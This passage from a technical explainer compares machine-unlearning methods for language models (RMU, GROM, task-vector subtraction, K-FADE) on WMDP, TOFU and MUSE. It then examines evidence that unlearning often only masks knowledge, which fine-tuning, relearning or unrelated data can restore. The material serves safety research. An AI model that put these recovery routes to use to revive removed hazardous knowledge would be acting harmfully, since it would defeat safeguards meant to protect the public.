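Reapplying the update lowered the score again, even in models fine-tuned on text from the forget set, and worked better with K-FADE's update than with RMU's or ELM's. The cross term between the two edits therefore can't have cancelled the update's effect, although accuracy scores don't measure how well the activation shifts added up. Reapplying the update helps only those who control the weights, so it offers no protection once the weights are public.

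### Training towards a chosen activation

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works on hidden activations directly. Li, Pan and colleagues introduced it together with WMDP in 2024. It chooses a layer ℓ and a random direction u, then trains the weights to minimise

average over forget set of ‖h_ℓ(x; θ) − c u‖² + a · average over retain set of ‖h_ℓ(x; θ) − h_ℓ(x; θ₀)‖²

The first term of RMU's loss pulls the activations for the forget set towards c u, a meaningless vector of length c. The second term holds the other activations in place, and the coefficient a sets the balance between the two. The gradient of the first term is 2J_ℓᵀ(h_ℓ − c u), averaged over the forget set, so each training step uses the weight Jacobian J_ℓ at the current weights. Because RMU relies on linearity only within each step, it can move the activations much further than a single first-order calculation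 could reliably predict.

The method does not change the layers above layer ℓ. This is safe on the retain set, because if the activation at layer ℓ is unchanged, so is the model's output. On the forget set, the later layers receive an activation unlike any from training, and the loss does not determine what output they produce from it. In the WMDP test, the output was often gibberish, as it was with K-FADE.

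### GROM

GROM, which Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026), in *GROM*, presented in August 2026, replaces the training with one closed-form edit per layer. It collects the vectors that enter an MLP's output matrix at the relevant tokens, as fact editing does with its keys. Let K_f hold s such keys from the forget set and K_r hold r keys from the retain set, and let D hold the wanted change in output for each forget key. The edit minimises

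(a_r/r)‖ΔW K_r‖² + (a_f/s)‖ΔW K_f − D‖² + μ‖ΔW‖²

and the solution is

ΔW = (a_f/s) D K_fᵀ [(a_r/r) K_r K_rᵀ + (a_f/s) K_f K_fᵀ + μI]⁻¹

The numbers a_r, a_f and μ weight the three terms. The solution is the least-squares one from fact editing, with an added penalty on the edit's size. It differs mainly in its keys, which can come from ordinary text without a marked subject, and in its targets, which steer the model away from answers instead of inserting new ones.

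For tests of memorised text, each column of D points away from the token to be forgotten:

d = −β α w / ‖w‖

Here w is that token's row in the final matrix that produces the logits, and β is the strength. The factor α protects common words. It is 1 minus the ratio of the token's frequency in the retain set to its frequency in the forget set, with negative values set to zero. A token that makes up 2% of the forget set and 0.5% of the retain set gets α = 0.75, and a token equally common in both gets α = 0. For WMDP, every column of D is the same random vector c u. This resembles RMU's target, except that GROM adds the vector to the layer's output instead of replacing the activation with it.

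As in fact editing, the linear formula gives the exact change in the edited matrix's output. But a token's logit falls by the planned amount only if that change passes through the later layers and the final normalisation unaltered. To remove memorised text, Batorski and colleagues therefore edit a block of late layers one at a time, collecting new keys after each edit. On TOFU, editing the same number of early layers badly damaged the model.

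They also tried editing other matrices. On WMDP, the average of the forgetting and general knowledge scores was 0.46 for the unedited model, 0.63 after editing the MLP's output matrix and 0.62 after editing attention's output matrix. Editing the MLP's up matrix or the query matrix left it at 0.46. This fits the algebra, since only the two output matrices add their results directly to the residual stream.

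GROM's WMDP edit changed one matrix in layer 8 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and took 12 seconds, compared with at least 20 minutes for the training-based methods. It lowered biology accuracy from 73% to 29%, but general knowledge also fell, from 65% to 55%. The training-based methods in that comparison lost more general knowledge, between 14 and 39 points. K-FADE lost only about one point on Zephyr, but the models and settings differ, so a direct comparison is unreliable.

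On TOFU, the overall score averages utility and forgetting. With 10% of the authors to forget, GROM scored 0.75, the best trained method scored 0.73, and the retrained model, which is the ideal, scored 0.70. A method that outscores the retrained model must be suppressing answers more strongly than retraining would, so the score measures suppression rather than similarity to a retrained model.

MUSE is a harder test, in which the model should forget the Harry Potter novels but keep what it learned from a fan wiki, or forget some BBC articles and keep others. Batorski and colleagues report these scores out of 100:

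| Method | Books: verbatim recall | Books: forgotten facts | Books: retained facts | News: verbatim recall | News: forgotten facts | News: retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.6 | 58.3 | 67.0 | 58.3 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| Retrained model | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 | 20.8 | 33.3 | 53.8 |
| SimNPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.3 | 2.3 | 44.8 | 39.7 |
| Task-vector subtraction | 99.3 | 35.6 | 62.6 | 77.4 | 58.8 | 47.9 |
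| GROM | 2.4 | 36.9 | 65.6 | 15.7 | 24.0 | 26.4 |

GROM did well on the books, but on the news it lost about half of the knowledge it was supposed to keep.

An explicit formula also makes it possible to calculate exactly how the edit would differ without any one example in the forget set, which could help a company account for individual deletion requests. In a forget set of 400 TOFU examples, the most influential one accounted for 4.2% of the edit's length.

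### Subtracting a task vector

Subtraction, the simplest of these methods, fine-tunes the model further on the forget set, takes the resulting task vector τ, and moves the original weights by −ατ. If activations were linear in the weights, this would shift the activations in the opposite direction from the extra training, scaled by α.

But subtracting the task vector does not generally produce the model that training without the forgotten data would have produced. In the one-number example, fine-tuning on the value 4 alone moves the answer from 2 to 4, so τ = 2. Subtracting half of τ from the original answer gives 1, which is correct, but subtracting all of it gives 0. The right amount to subtract depends on the retained values, and the task vector contains no information about them. With many weights, the direction is usually wrong too, because subtraction has no counterpart to H_r⁻¹.

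Curvature adds a further error. If fine-tuning raises the toy neuron's w from 3 to 3.5, h rises by 3.25, but lowering w from 3 to 2.5 reduces h by only 2.75.

Subtraction worked poorly on MUSE, leaving verbatim recall of the books almost unchanged and increasing it for the news articles. The original model could already recite the books, so fine-tuning may have added little to that ability, and the task vector may have consisted mostly of other changes. Subtracting the vector at a different strength might also have worked better.

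### Does the knowledge disappear?

One of GROM's own results is an example of masking. On a set of factual questions, its best version edited only the final matrix that produces the logits. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of original answers that the model still predicted fell from 40.4% to 4.1%. An edit to the final matrix can't change any hidden activation, so everything the model had computed about these facts remained in its hidden activations.

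Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, first released in May 2025, argue that such masking is common. Their explanation starts from edits E_i to the layers' weight matrices W_i. Leaving out the activation functions for simplicity, the change in the output is

Σ_i W_L ⋯ E_i ⋯ W_1 x + Σ_{i<j} W_L ⋯ E_j ⋯ E_i ⋯ W_1 x + …

They argue that the first sum dominates when edits are small or localised. The edits can then change which token ranks first without changing the hidden activations much, so the forgetting is easy to reverse. Large edits in many layers add products that permanently distort the activations.

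The first half of this is plausible, because if the right token leads by 0.1 in the logits, a shift of 0.2 is enough to change the answer. But whether an edit's effect is linear doesn't determine whether the edit can be reversed. Deleting a direction from an output matrix has an exactly linear effect at that layer, but it removes whatever the layer was writing in that direction. An edit far outside the linear range is easy to reverse for anyone who has kept a copy of the edit.

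Their measurements are more informative than the expansion, because they include hidden activations. They used gradient ascent, which simply raises the loss on the forget set, to make the model Yi-6B forget scientific abstracts and computer code in 100 successive requests. They then retrained it briefly on the forget set. The distance below is how far the average activation moved, in the two directions where the original activations varied most, averaged over layers. Accuracy on the forget set was 78.9% at the start:

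| Learning rate for unlearning | Accuracy after unlearning | Distance | Accuracy after relearning | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 9.6 | 80.8% | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 11.5 | 80.0% | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | about 0% | 133 | 2.1% | 105 |

After unlearning, all three models appear to have forgotten most of the material, but the third already differs from the others in its distances. Its accuracy on the retain set also fell to zero and didn't recover, so the model was broken and had not forgotten selectively.

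Relearning from the forget set is a weak test of masking, since the model could be learning the material afresh. Xu and colleagues therefore also tried unrelated data, which raised one model's accuracy from zero to 65.7%. This is much better evidence that the information had survived. Some of the recovery must still be in general language ability, because a model that had never seen these abstracts would predict many of their words.

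The distance is less reliable as a general indicator. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent moved the activations by 2.56, and relearning raised accuracy to 77.2%. Another method, NPO, moved them by only 1.26 at its highest learning rate, but relearning raised accuracy to just 43.6%. The distance is based on the average position along two directions, so it can evidently miss damage elsewhere.

RMU behaves much like gradient ascent, although it targets hidden activations. At the lowest learning rate, accuracy on the forget set fell to 48.9%, and relearning raised it to 79.8%. At the highest learning rate, it fell to 2.3% and relearning raised it to 45.5%, but accuracy on the retain set had also fallen, to 5.1%.

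The best candidate for lasting, selective forgetting is a method that updates only the most influential weights. In Yi-6B, it lowered accuracy on the forget set to 27.8% and on the retain set by 14 points. Training on unrelated data then raised forget-set accuracy only to 31.5%. Xu and colleagues rightly call the forgetting only "seemingly irreversible", because this experiment did not test relearning from the forget set. In the main experiments, retraining on even a tenth of that set had been enough to undo the forgetting.

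The 2026 methods don't change this picture much. Fine-tuning largely reverses K-FADE's effect on WMDP. Batorski and colleagues argue that GROM removes content permanently because its effect survives rounding the weights to 4 bits. On the MUSE books, rounding raised verbatim recall from 0 to 72.5 for SimNPO but only from 2.4 to 2.9 for GROM. This shows that GROM's edit is large enough to survive rounding, but it is not good evidence that the content was removed. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, rounding left an unlearned model's accuracy at zero, while relearning restored it to 78.2%.
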